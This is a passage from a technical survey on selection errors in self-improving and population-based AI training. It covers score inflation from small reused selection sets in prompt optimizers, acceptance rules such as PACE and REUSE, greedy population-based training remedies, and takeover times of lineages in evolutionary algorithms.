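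| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Final inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the selection set and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it was just short of significance. A developer would have been most misled on that dataset, because with 16 items the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

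The 256-item set produced better agents than the 16-item set on TREC but not on the other two tasks. Large improvements were possible on TREC, and more accurate scores helped the loop find them. On GSM8K, no arrangement gained more than 3.1 points. A better evaluator helps only if the model writes good rewrites for it to select. The larger set also required 16 times as many scorings.

Part of the inflation could come from a selection set that was unusually easy from the start. Hu and Tang checked this by subtracting the starting instruction's gap between the two scores. With 16 items, the remaining inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the second half of the run. Most of it built up early, and it grew more slowly after that.

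This slowdown is consistent with lock-in. With 16 items, test scores overstated the gain from changes accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what the winner's curse formula predicts. Later changes were compared with a version that had already won on the same questions. Scores overstated the gain from those accepted by 5.2 points, while the formula for fresh questions predicts 9.7. But the overstatement may also be smaller because later rewrites share some of the current version's luck, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

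A smaller experiment suggests that lock-in may even have helped. Hu and Tang drew a new selection set of 64 TREC questions in every round, so that no lucky score could carry over. Over three runs, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the average real gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. The loops with fresh questions also produced fewer valid rewrites per round, which may explain some of the difference.

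The same gap between reported and real progress appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, that started from a better, already competent instruction. With 16 selection items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real results were a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These are averages over eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the first four.

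### Reported and real progress in a population

GEPA, the evolutionary prompt optimizer from the previous section, keeps a pool of programs. A language model analyzes a program's failures and writes a new instruction. If the revised program does well on a few training questions, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the program with the highest selection-set score.

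Hu and Tang ran GEPA five times in each setup, using a Qwen3.5-4B model with fixed weights. With 16 selection items and a budget of 1,000 scorings, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's developers measured their published results on separate test sets, so these findings apply only to the scores GEPA uses during its search.

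More search made the overstatement worse. After 2,250 scorings on TREC, the pool in the 16-item runs held 91 programs on average, and the winner's gain was overstated by 26.5 points. The winner's curse formula gives only 14.1 points for a pool of that size because it treats the programs as independent draws, whereas GEPA picks parents for new programs by their scores on the same 16 questions.

Yet the small set did not produce worse programs. After 2,250 scorings, the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256, which are too close to rank. Adding a program to the pool takes 256 scorings with the large set and 16 with the small one. In the first 1,000 scorings, the 16-item runs therefore included about ten times as many rounds of studying failures and proposing a change as the 256-item runs. This extra search seems to have made up for the small set's poorer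 choices.

MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, writes a list of instructions at the start and then runs a fixed number of trials to pick the best, so a larger set doesn't reduce the search. In Hu and Tang's runs, the real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. The larger set did better in all five runs, but it also used 16 times as many scorings.

### Rules for accepting a change

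A loop that accepts every higher score will accept many that are higher only by chance, so several researchers have proposed stricter acceptance rules. Hu and Tang compared five kinds.

| Rule | When the best candidate replaces the current version |
|---|---|
| Keep if better | It scores higher on the selection set |
| Exact test | It beats the current version on so many more questions than it loses that chance would produce such a result at most 5 percent of the time |
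| Select then confirm | It is the best candidate on one half of the selection set and also beats the current version on the other half |
| Bayesian threshold | Its estimated true gain is positive after a discount for noise and for the usual quality of new candidates |
| PACE | A series of bets on its success reaches 20 times the starting stake |

The exact test, known as McNemar's test, ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. On the remaining questions, two equally good versions would each win about half the time. Five wins and no losses would then happen by chance once in 32 tries, which is rare enough to pass, but four wins and no losses would happen once in 16 tries, which is too often to pass.

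The Bayesian threshold depends on the average true effect m of the candidates the model writes, the spread s of those effects, and the noise e of the comparison. If the candidates' errors are independent, the measured gain must exceed −m × e²/s². If the average candidate lowers the true score by 5 points, the spread is 5 points, and the noise on 16 questions is about 8 points, the threshold is about 13 points. With 256 questions, the noise falls to 2 points and the threshold to 0.8. Keeping any candidate that scores higher than the current version is the best rule for a single decision only if the average true effect is zero. Hu and Tang estimated m and s from pilot runs in which they measured every candidate on a large set.

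*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats the decision to accept a change as a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the questions one at a time. Whenever the two versions differ on a question, it bets half its money on the new one, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the change as soon as the money reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the average amount of money stays at or below 1. The chance of reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would push the average above 1. This limit holds whenever the test stops, so it can stop early when the evidence is clear.

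That guarantee covers one candidate at a time, and the chance of an error still grows over a run. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a rule that wrongly accepts a given bad candidate one time in four. After three independent tries, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 58 percent. The guarantee also requires that the candidate was not chosen for its results on the same questions. A loop that tests the best of four candidates on a reused set breaks that condition.

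### Why stricter rules did not improve whole runs

Strict rules did well on single decisions. Hu and Tang took candidates from earlier runs and applied each rule to fresh sets of 16 questions. On average, a keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while a Bayesian threshold decision raised it by 0.28. In the settings where both rules could run, the threshold's advantage was 0.77 points. PACE gained only 0.02 points, because 16 questions rarely yield enough wins for it to accept a change. The threshold helped mainly by accepting changes less often, in 8 percent of decisions compared with 44 percent for keep-if-better. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

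None of the rules tested in the main study beat keep-if-better over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian threshold ended an average of 2.1 points behind, give or take about 2.2 points. Select then confirm ended 1.6 points behind, which could be chance. The exact test ended 7.4 points behind on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one.

The exact test lost so much because it almost never accepted a change. In the 16 TREC runs with 16 items, it accepted three changes in total. Many of the first rewrites were real improvements of several points, but 16 items are too few to confirm them. Rejecting an improvement loses the points it would have added and also makes later rewrites start from a worse instruction. The single-decision experiment doesn't include this second loss.

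Lock-in probably also narrowed the difference between the rules. Once a loop has accepted a version with a lucky score, another version needs a large gain to pass keep-if-better, so a stricter rule has fewer bad changes left to stop. The pilot runs may also have given poor estimates of the candidates. The Bayesian threshold did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from one pilot run.

The stricter rule did better where there was little to gain. With 64 items on GSM8K, the exact test gained 2.7 points, while keep-if-better lost 1.1. A developer who expects most changes to be harmful has good reason to use a strict rule, but it may be hard to know in advance whether most changes will be harmful.

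The whole-run comparison did not include PACE as published. In their earlier runs, with three seeds per setting, Hu and Tang used a related test that adjusts the size of its bets. With 16 items, it accepted no changes. With 64 items on TREC, runs using this test gained 16.0 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one, compared with 17.8 and 15.4 for keep-if-better.

Shawn's own results are more favourable, and the choice of experiments explains much of the difference. Small Qwen2.5 models with fixed weights evolved their instructions on a selection set of 40 questions, and Shawn checked every accepted change on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE accepted only that change, while 30 to 42 percent of the changes that keep-if-better accepted brought no gain on the 120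 questions. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-weight model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, but Shawn attributes this gap to a few bad runs and doesn't consider it reliable.

The second experiment had no large improvement to find. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100 percent of which brought no gain, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes and stayed at the starting level. Useless changes don't always lower accuracy, though. With the largest model, none of the changes that keep-if-better accepted counted as a gain, but accuracy still ended where it began.

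In these two experiments, the available improvement was either huge or absent, so a cautious rule would miss little. When Shawn made the planted flaw milder, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18. This is consistent with the TREC runs, where many of the useful changes were of moderate size. PACE prevents pointless changes, and it used about 18 percent fewer scorings than keep-if-better in the planted-flaw experiment. The evidence doesn't show that it produces better agents when many moderate improvements are available.

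### The theory of reused test data

Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis. Their theory distinguishes candidates that exist before anyone sees the results from candidates built afterwards. For example, if 100 answer sheets for a test of 100 yes-or-no questions are filled in by tossing coins, the best sheet will score about 63 percent through the winner's curse alone. If the examiner then reveals only whether each sheet scored above or below half, a cheat can reverse every answer on the below-half sheets and answer each question by majority vote among all 100. The combined sheet will score about 79 percent, although making it requires no knowledge of the subject.

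A correction for the number of sheets accounts for the first result but not the second, because the cheat used the test's feedback to build the final sheet. Two well-known remedies from 2015 therefore limit the feedback. The reusable holdout (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) adds noise to the results it returns and reveals new information only when results on the test and training data clearly differ. The Ladder (Blum and Hardt), designed for competition leaderboards, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best.

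*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle competitions found less overfitting from reusing test sets than worst-case theory predicts. But those test sets usually contain thousands of items, so the finding is weak evidence about a loop with only 16 items.

Limiting the feedback isn't enough to prevent inflation in such a loop, because even a series of yes-or-no decisions carries enough information to fit a version to a tiny test. In Hu and Tang's main study, the model never saw a selection-set score or question. The set could influence the search only through decisions to accept or reject, and inflation still reached 13 to 20 points with 16 items.

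Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, worked out how much stricter the test must be. Their method, REUSE, also returns only the decision. It counts every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current round and divides a total error allowance, such as 5 percent, among them. Each sequence determines which candidates the search would propose next, so REUSE can treat the reused set like a long list of ordinary tests. With a 5 percent allowance, there is a 95 percent probability that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement, a guarantee that PACE does not offer for a whole run.

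As the number of possible sequences grows, so does the number of wins a candidate needs to be accepted. With eight candidates per round and a total error allowance of 5 percent, half of it assigned to this test, a candidate in the first round needs at least 11 wins and no losses. In round 100, after five accepted changes, a candidate needs 69 wins and no losses. On a set of 16 questions, no result would be strong enough for a second acceptance.

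Sun and colleagues therefore tested REUSE on sets of 2,000 and 10,000 items. For 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a program that trains classifiers to recognise types of forest. The REUSE runs kept one current version of the program. Up to 20.7 percent of the changes accepted by existing methods were false improvements, compared with none for REUSE. REUSE's final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of that of the best competing methods. As in Hu and Tang's experiments, better decisions about which changes to accept did not lead to a better final agent.

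### Measuring the real gain

A developer can leave the search unchanged and correct only the final reported score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, called SIREN. When the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of questions that the search never used. It randomly splits the pool in half, weights each candidate according to its score on one half, and computes the weighted average score on the other. After ten such splits, it averages the results and estimates their uncertainty.

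Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. The highest score on the shortlist exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, so the comparison favours SIREN. With the paper's settings, a candidate that scores 40 percent gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30 percent. SIREN therefore estimates something close to the average score of the shortlist, whereas most developers deploy the candidate with the highest score.

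Zhang and colleagues checked each method against fresh data for the rule it describes, and the typical errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods correctly judged whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. SIREN's main contribution is a measure of uncertainty that includes the effect of selection. SIREN starts only after the search has ended, so it doesn't correct the choices that produced the shortlist.

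Hu and Tang recommend a simpler check. The developer sets aside some audit questions, never uses them for selection, and scores only the starting and final versions on them. They compared this audit with other estimates in 151 runs with 16 selection items. In the table, bias is the average overstatement of the gain, and typical error is the root-mean-square error, both in points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra scorings | Bias | Typical error |
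|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | 0 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's report, discounted for noise | 0 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit with 64 questions adds a tenth to the number of scorings in the loop and reduces the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Enlarging the selection set to 64 items would quadruple the number of scorings and still leave a typical error of 9.0 points in the loop's own report. The discount for noise removes most of the average bias without extra scorings, but it is unreliable for individual tasks, where the remaining bias under keep-if-better ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points.

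Even the 64-question audit is imprecise. Its typical error is 5.7 points, and the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The audit is also unbiased only if it doesn't influence selection. If a developer ran ten equally good loops and published the one with the best audit result, the winner's curse would return, and the published gain would be about 9 points too high, assuming independent errors.

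## Judging agents before their training has run its course

Scoring agents too early can mislead selection even when the evaluator has no noise and no inherited error. The scores may be exactly right about the agents as they are now, but selection should depend on how good those agents and their descendants will become. Repeated scoring and larger test sets don't help, because they only measure current performance more precisely.

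### Learning curves that cross

Suppose two neural networks are learning the same game. Network A will level off at 60 points and network B at 90, but B takes four times as long to reach the same fraction of its final score. After t million training steps, A scores 60 × (1 − e^(−t/5)) and B scores 90 × (1 − e^(−t/20)).

| Training steps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 38 | 20 |
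| 10 million | 52 | 35 |
| 20 million | 59 | 57 |
| 40 million | 60 | 78 |
| 100 million | 60 | 89 |

A system that compares the two after 10 million steps, or at any other point in the first 21 million, will overwrite B with a copy of A and finish at 60 points instead of 89. In population-based training, the copy also replaces B's hyperparameters, which may be the reason B would have reached 90. A later random change could bring similar settings back, but an agent with those settings would have to survive the same early comparison.

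### Why population-based training is greedy

Jaderberg and colleagues described population-based training as greedy, meaning that it always takes the option that looks best at the moment. In their Atari experiments, populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, which they attributed to greedy copying in a population with too little variety.

The learning rate is the standard example. A network with a high learning rate takes large steps and keeps overshooting good weights. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle, so the score rises at once, but the network then explores slowly and may never leave a mediocre solution. Developers who set the rate by hand often keep it high for much of training. Population-based training instead favors whichever member lowers its rate first and copies its low rate to the others.

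In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) call this hyperparameter collapse. They distinguish it from diversity collapse, in which repeated copying makes the members so alike that they all get stuck in the same place. To isolate diversity collapse, they fixed every hyperparameter and copied only weights. On some tasks, the population still did worse than 32 networks trained separately.

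The scoring interval determines how greedy the method is. A change spreads only if it improves the score by the next comparison, so short intervals favour quick gains. Longer intervals give members that improve slowly more time, but failing members also use computing resources for longer, and the hyperparameters adapt less often. If the interval is as long as the whole run, the method becomes random search, which trains each network separately with its own random settings and keeps the best one at the end.

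Doulazmi and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated robots that learn to move. Each method trained 32 agents, and population-based training selected among them every million steps. The table shows the best agent's average reward across the middle half of seven runs.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Population-based, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Population-based, 1 billion |
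|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

Random search overtook population-based training most clearly on Walker2D. Population-based training was ahead after 50 million steps but gained almost nothing afterwards, while random search more than doubled its reward. Hopper is an exception, since the two methods stayed close throughout.

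Longer intervals before selection helped, but the best interval depended on the task. Of the four tested, 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search, so selection was useful when it came late enough.

Choosing hyperparameters more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. A variant called PB2 replaces random changes with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to predict good settings, but it also fell behind random search on the long runs. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. Such variants are guaranteed to approach the results of the greedy hyperparameter schedule, which may be worse than those of the best schedule.

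### Scoring the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, try to identify promising networks before they score well. Their method, FIRE PBT, assumes that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

In the simplest version, a greedy group runs ordinary population-based training. A second group, the parent group, has to produce weights that improve quickly once they train with the greedy group's hyperparameters. Other workers carry out trial runs to measure this:

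1. A free worker copies the weights of the parent-group member that has waited longest for a trial.
2. It copies the hyperparameters of the best member of the greedy group and trains with them, recording the score at regular intervals.
3. The system compares the resulting curve with those of other trials. If one curve starts lower, the comparison begins where that curve reaches the other's starting score. Both curves then get the same number of further steps, and the one with the higher best score wins.
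4. The sum of a member's leads and deficits in these comparisons becomes its score for selection within the parent group.
5. If a trial run is improving significantly faster than the greedy-group member it borrowed hyperparameters from, that member copies the trial's weights.

A high learning rate can therefore survive in the parent group. Networks trained with it may score poorly while the rate is high, but they improve quickly when a trial lowers it. With more than two groups, each parent group gets its scores from trials that use the hyperparameters of the next group down, so the finished network has trained with each group's settings in turn.

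Dalibard and Jaderberg tested FIRE on ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, with 50 workers and five runs per method. They then trained new networks from scratch with the learning-rate schedules the runs had found, which separates the quality of a schedule from the effect of any lucky weights. Schedules from ordinary population-based training gave 71.7 percent accuracy, those from FIRE gave 76.5 percent, and a hand-tuned schedule gave 76.6 percent. With only 22 workers, FIRE still reached 76.0 percent. It also learned faster and reached higher rewards than ordinary population-based training on two simulated robots, with three runs per method.

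On ImageNet, FIRE recovered almost all the performance lost to greedy selection, but it used 18 of its 50 workers for trials and only matched a known schedule. It would be most useful on tasks without a known good schedule.

The rate of improvement can also mislead. In the crossing-curves example, network A is gaining 5 points per million steps when it reaches 35 points, compared with 2.75 for B at the same score, so comparing their rates at that score would still pick the wrong network. At 55 points, B is improving faster, gaining 1.75 points per million steps to A's 1. FIRE avoids some of these mistakes by giving both networks similar hyperparameters, but one of them may still level off sooner.

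### Selecting at several intervals at once

Doulazmi and colleagues consider FIRE's assumption too strong and argue that the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly. Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 agents into four sub-populations of eight, each with its own interval between selections: 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. The groups that select more often improve quickly, and comparing them with the slower groups shows whether their early gains have hurt long-term performance.

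At each selection, the best two agents in a group replace the worst two, with small changes to the hyperparameters. Better agents from other groups can migrate in to replace the next two from the bottom. If the migrant comes from a slower group, the receiving agent copies both the migrant's weights and its hyperparameters, because a slow group that is ahead suggests that the fast one has been too greedy. If the migrant comes from a faster group, the receiving agent copies only the weights and takes its hyperparameters from the best agent in its own group. A slow group can therefore use what a fast group has learned without inheriting a learning rate that fell too early.

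After a billion steps, MF-PBT was ahead on all five tasks, scoring 23,793 on Humanoid and 9,545 on Walker2D, compared with 17,713 and 7,005 for random search. It was also ahead after 50 million steps, though its lead over ordinary population-based training on Walker2D was only 30 points. Always transferring migrants' hyperparameters with them worsened results on most tasks, especially Humanoid, but made little difference on Hopper. Doulazmi and colleagues didn't compare MF-PBT with FIRE, which has no public code, so we don't know which remedy works better.

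The method needs enough agents to fill several groups. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) proposes a version for small populations. A single population starts with a short interval and restarts with a longer one when progress stalls, for example when, over a set number of rounds, the best score has risen by less than one standard deviation of the run's earlier scores. At a restart, half the networks get new random weights and half keep a shrunken, noisy version of the old ones. Across eight tasks, with a budget of eight full training runs, this matched or beat five earlier variants on average. However, the networks must regain lost performance after each restart, so the method needs fewer agents but repeats some training.

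### Agents that are good ancestors

A coding agent that rewrites its own code raises a similar problem, although its model's weights stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select agents with high benchmark scores as parents. But an agent that repairs software well may be poor at improving itself, and a lower-scoring agent may have better descendants.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well the scores used to choose parents predict success in later generations. For each agent in a finished search, they compared this selection score with the best score among the agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection score and 0.44 for that of SICA, another self-improving coding agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27.

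Their own system scores an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It divides the total number of tests the clade has passed by the total number it has taken. If an agent and its descendants have passed 30 of 50 tests, the estimate is 60 percent, even if the agent itself passed only 2 of 10. When Wang and colleagues tested this estimate, they left out the branch with the best descendant to avoid predicting a result from itself. The correlations were then 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

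These figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the advantage is much smaller on SWE-bench (0.51, compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA) and larger on Polyglot (0.87, compared with 0.36 and 0.27).

Despite the weak correlations, agents that code well may still tend to produce good descendants. An agent's own score comes from a limited number of tests, and noise in that score would lower the correlation even if coding ability perfectly matched the quality of descendants. The clade estimate pools more tests, so its advantage may come partly from lower noise. The outcome is also a maximum, which tends to be higher for agents with more descendants. An experiment that scored each parent many times and gave every parent the same number of children would separate these effects.

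The clade estimate also can't help with a new agent, because until the agent has descendants, its clade contains only itself and the estimate is its own pass rate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses partly at random, so that agents with few results still have a chance of being chosen. It also decides separately whether to create a new agent or give an existing one another test. With the published settings, 800 tests allow about 55 agents, or about 15 tests each.

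After 800 tests, the best agent solved 56.7 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50 percent for SICA, which hit repeated errors partway through. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks. A longer run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that the search works. The success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent on those tasks, and from 34.8 to 40.1 percent on tasks from a related benchmark that were not in the selection set. The longer run wasn't compared with another method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging whole clades.

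### Cheap tests first

Program search often judges finished programs early, filtering them with tests that need little compute before running those that need more, as in AlphaEvolve's cascade. Successive halving applies the idea to hyperparameters by training many settings briefly, stopping the worse half, training the rest for twice as long, and repeating.

A preliminary test can save a lot of compute. Suppose a full test takes 20 times as much compute as a preliminary one, and a tenth of programs pass the preliminary test. The average compute per program falls from 20 units to 3, so the same budget covers 6.7 times as many programs. Even if the preliminary test wrongly rejects a third of the good programs at random, more than four times as many good programs reach the full test, provided that writing extra programs takes little compute.

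Systematic rejections are harder to make up for. One program might handle n items in n² microseconds, while another needs 5,000 microseconds to set up and 10 more per item. On a test with 50 items, the first takes 2.5 milliseconds and the second 5.5, so the filter ranks the first higher. With 10,000 items, the first takes 100 seconds and the second about a tenth of a second. A filter that uses only small inputs will reject every program of the second type, however many the search produces.

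A filter can also discard a useful intermediate step. A new approach may fail easy tests because of a small bug that the next edit would fix. If the system never lets a rejected program become a parent, it loses the approach. A developer can check for both problems by running the full test on a random sample of rejected programs. As another precaution, Hyperband runs successive halving several times, each time with a different balance between the number of settings and the training time per setting.

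### Protecting new lineages

A late arrival faces a further disadvantage, since it has to compete with lineages that selection has improved for many generations. *ALPS* (Hornby, 2006) divides the population into layers by age, meaning how long an agent's lineage has been evolving. A new random agent starts young, but a child takes the age of its oldest parent plus one, so an old lineage can't become young again by having children.

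Each layer has an age limit, and agents compete only within their layer. An agent that exceeds the limit must win a place in the next layer or be removed. At regular intervals, the system fills the youngest layer with new random agents. These agents and their descendants therefore have time to improve before they compete with the best older agents. In Hornby's tests on a design problem, the method found better designs more reliably than four other evolutionary algorithms, and descendants of agents created midway through a run moved the population away from mediocre solutions.

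Islands also keep lineages apart, but unlike age layers, they don't ensure that competitors have had equal time to develop. Age layers still don't protect a slow starter from a fast one of the same age. In the crossing-curves example, A and B would share a layer, and A would still win the early comparison. The constant supply of new agents also uses compute that could go to improving the best ones.

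### When early selection pays

A low early score sometimes means that an agent will never recover, in which case keeping it wastes computing. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) found a strong case for early selection in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained groups of eight Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, updating a small set of added weights. The tasks were puzzles (Enigmata), a mixture of mathematics, science and coding (Nemotron), and two sets of personal-assistant jobs (Gaia2 and AppWorld).

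The system's selection rule is cautious because the validation scores are noisy. It compares learners that have used the same amount of computing time. A learner is replaced only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best score by more than 5 percent of that score and more than one standard deviation of the group's scores. A learner that trails by less may keep its weights and have its hyperparameters changed. Decisions can still start half an hour into a 66-hour run, with a pause of at least 40 minutes after each change.

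To test whether these decisions help, Xu and colleagues ran a variant that started with the same eight sets of hyperparameters but made no population decisions during training, so each learner trained on its own. The table gives test results in percent, averaged over the last fifth of the run. The "best" learner is the one with the highest validation score.

| Tasks | Mean, no decisions | Mean, with decisions | Best, no decisions | Best, with decisions |
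|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 45.9 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 75.6 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 52.7 | 63.2 | 51.1 | 64.2 |

Population decisions improved every figure, but the averages may overstate the benefit for a developer who needs only one model. On Nemotron, the average learner in the population scored 14.7 points higher than the average separate learner, while the best scored only 2 points higher than the best separate learner. Much of the improvement came from replacing learners that had failed.

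The result for the best learner also has an exception, on AppWorld's challenge tasks. Xu and colleagues trained another eight learners separately, all with the original hand-tuned settings, and the best of these reached 68.4 percent, compared with the population's 64.2. The choice of the best learner is uncertain because AppWorld's validation set has only 55 tasks. In the population, the learner with the lowest validation score reached 67.2 percent on the challenge tasks, beating the learner with the highest validation score.

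Early selection helped most when training was unstable. Xu and colleagues repeated the Enigmata experiment with poor starting hyperparameters, including a learning rate that was too high. Separate learners improved at first, then got much worse and ended at an average of 40.9 percent. Selection without hyperparameter changes raised the average to 70.1 percent, and the full method raised it to 76.4 percent. A falling score was a reliable warning here because the failing learners didn't recover by themselves.

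The population also avoided the early fall in learning rate that greedy selection can cause. On Enigmata with good starting settings, the learning rate rose and then fell. Most of these comparisons used one population per condition, though a second run on Nemotron gave a similar mean of 59.8 percent.

Xu and colleagues didn't vary the scoring interval or continue the runs long enough to see whether separate learners would eventually catch up. On Walker2D, population-based training was also ahead at 50 million steps, the usual training length for most of those robot tasks, and fell behind only in a run twenty times as long. Selecting early therefore does no harm if a developer's training budget runs out before population-based training falls behind.

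## How one wrong score spreads through a population

If the system copies an agent because of a mistakenly high score, and later copies its copies, the agent's descendants may replace all the others. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this takeover. Real improvements spread through a population by the same process.

### The speed of takeover

Imagine a population of 100 agents in which one agent wins every comparison with the others. To fill the next generation, the system holds 100 two-way tournaments, each of which draws two agents at random and copies the higher scorer. A tournament produces a copy of the top agent unless both draws miss it and its existing copies. If these make up a share p of the population, their expected share in the next round is 1 − (1 − p)². Starting from one agent in 100, the share after t rounds is

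**share = 1 − 0.99^(2^t)**

| Rounds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The share of the population descended from the wrongly scored agent roughly doubles each round at first, so a developer who inspects the population after four rounds will find 85 percent of it unaffected. After five more rounds, hardly any other lineage is left.

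The formula leaves out chance, which matters while only one copy exists. The probability that all 200 draws in the first round miss the top agent is 0.99^200, or 13 percent. If we count later rounds as well, its lineage dies out about 20 percent of the time. Always carrying the top scorer over unchanged removes this risk, but it also protects an overrated agent.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb (1991) calculated takeover times for several ways of choosing parents. They define takeover time as the number of rounds until copies of the best agent fill all but one place in the population. The table applies their formulas to a population of n = 100.

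| Scheme | Takeover time | Rounds for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way tournaments | (ln n + ln ln n) / ln 2 | 9 |
| Eight-way tournaments | (ln n + ln ln n) / ln 8 | 3 |
| Linear ranking, where the top agent gets two copies on average and the bottom agent none | Same as two-way tournaments | 9 |
| Genitor, which picks parents by linear ranking and replaces the worst agent, one at a time | ln(n − 1) / 2 | 2.3 |
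| Selection in proportion to score, with scores spread evenly from zero to the maximum | n ln n − 1 | 460 |

The first four schemes use only the order of the scores, so an agent that leads by half a point because of an error takes over as quickly as one that leads by 50. In proportionate selection, a larger error spreads faster. If all the other agents have equal scores, an agent with a score 10 percent higher needs about 96 rounds to reach a 99 percent share, while one with three times their score needs eight or nine.

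All these times describe copying alone. Real systems also change the copies, and a change can improve a rival or spoil the winner's advantage.

### Which errors the copies inherit

An agent can take over only if its copies keep winning. Rudolph (2000), in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, calculated the chance of takeover when tournaments sometimes pick the wrong winner. The system repeatedly draws two agents and replaces the loser with a copy of the winner. If a newcomer and its copies beat the other agents with odds of r to 1, the newcomer takes over a population of n agents with probability

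**(r^n − r^(n−1)) / (r^n − 1)**

For a large population and r above 1, this is close to 1 − 1/r. We can apply the formula to the earlier example, where two agents had true qualities of 50 and 47 points and each scoring had a noise of 5 points. The 47-point agent now joins 99 agents that all have a true quality of 50.

| Newcomer | Chance of winning a comparison | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
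| No inherited error, one scoring each | 34% | Practically zero |
| Inherited error of 5 points in its favour, one scoring each | 61% | 36% |
| The same inherited error, 25 scorings each | 92% | 91% |

Without an inherited error, the newcomer may win once or twice by luck, but its copies then lose more often than they win. An inherited error gives every copy the same unfair advantage, so repeated scoring makes a takeover more likely.

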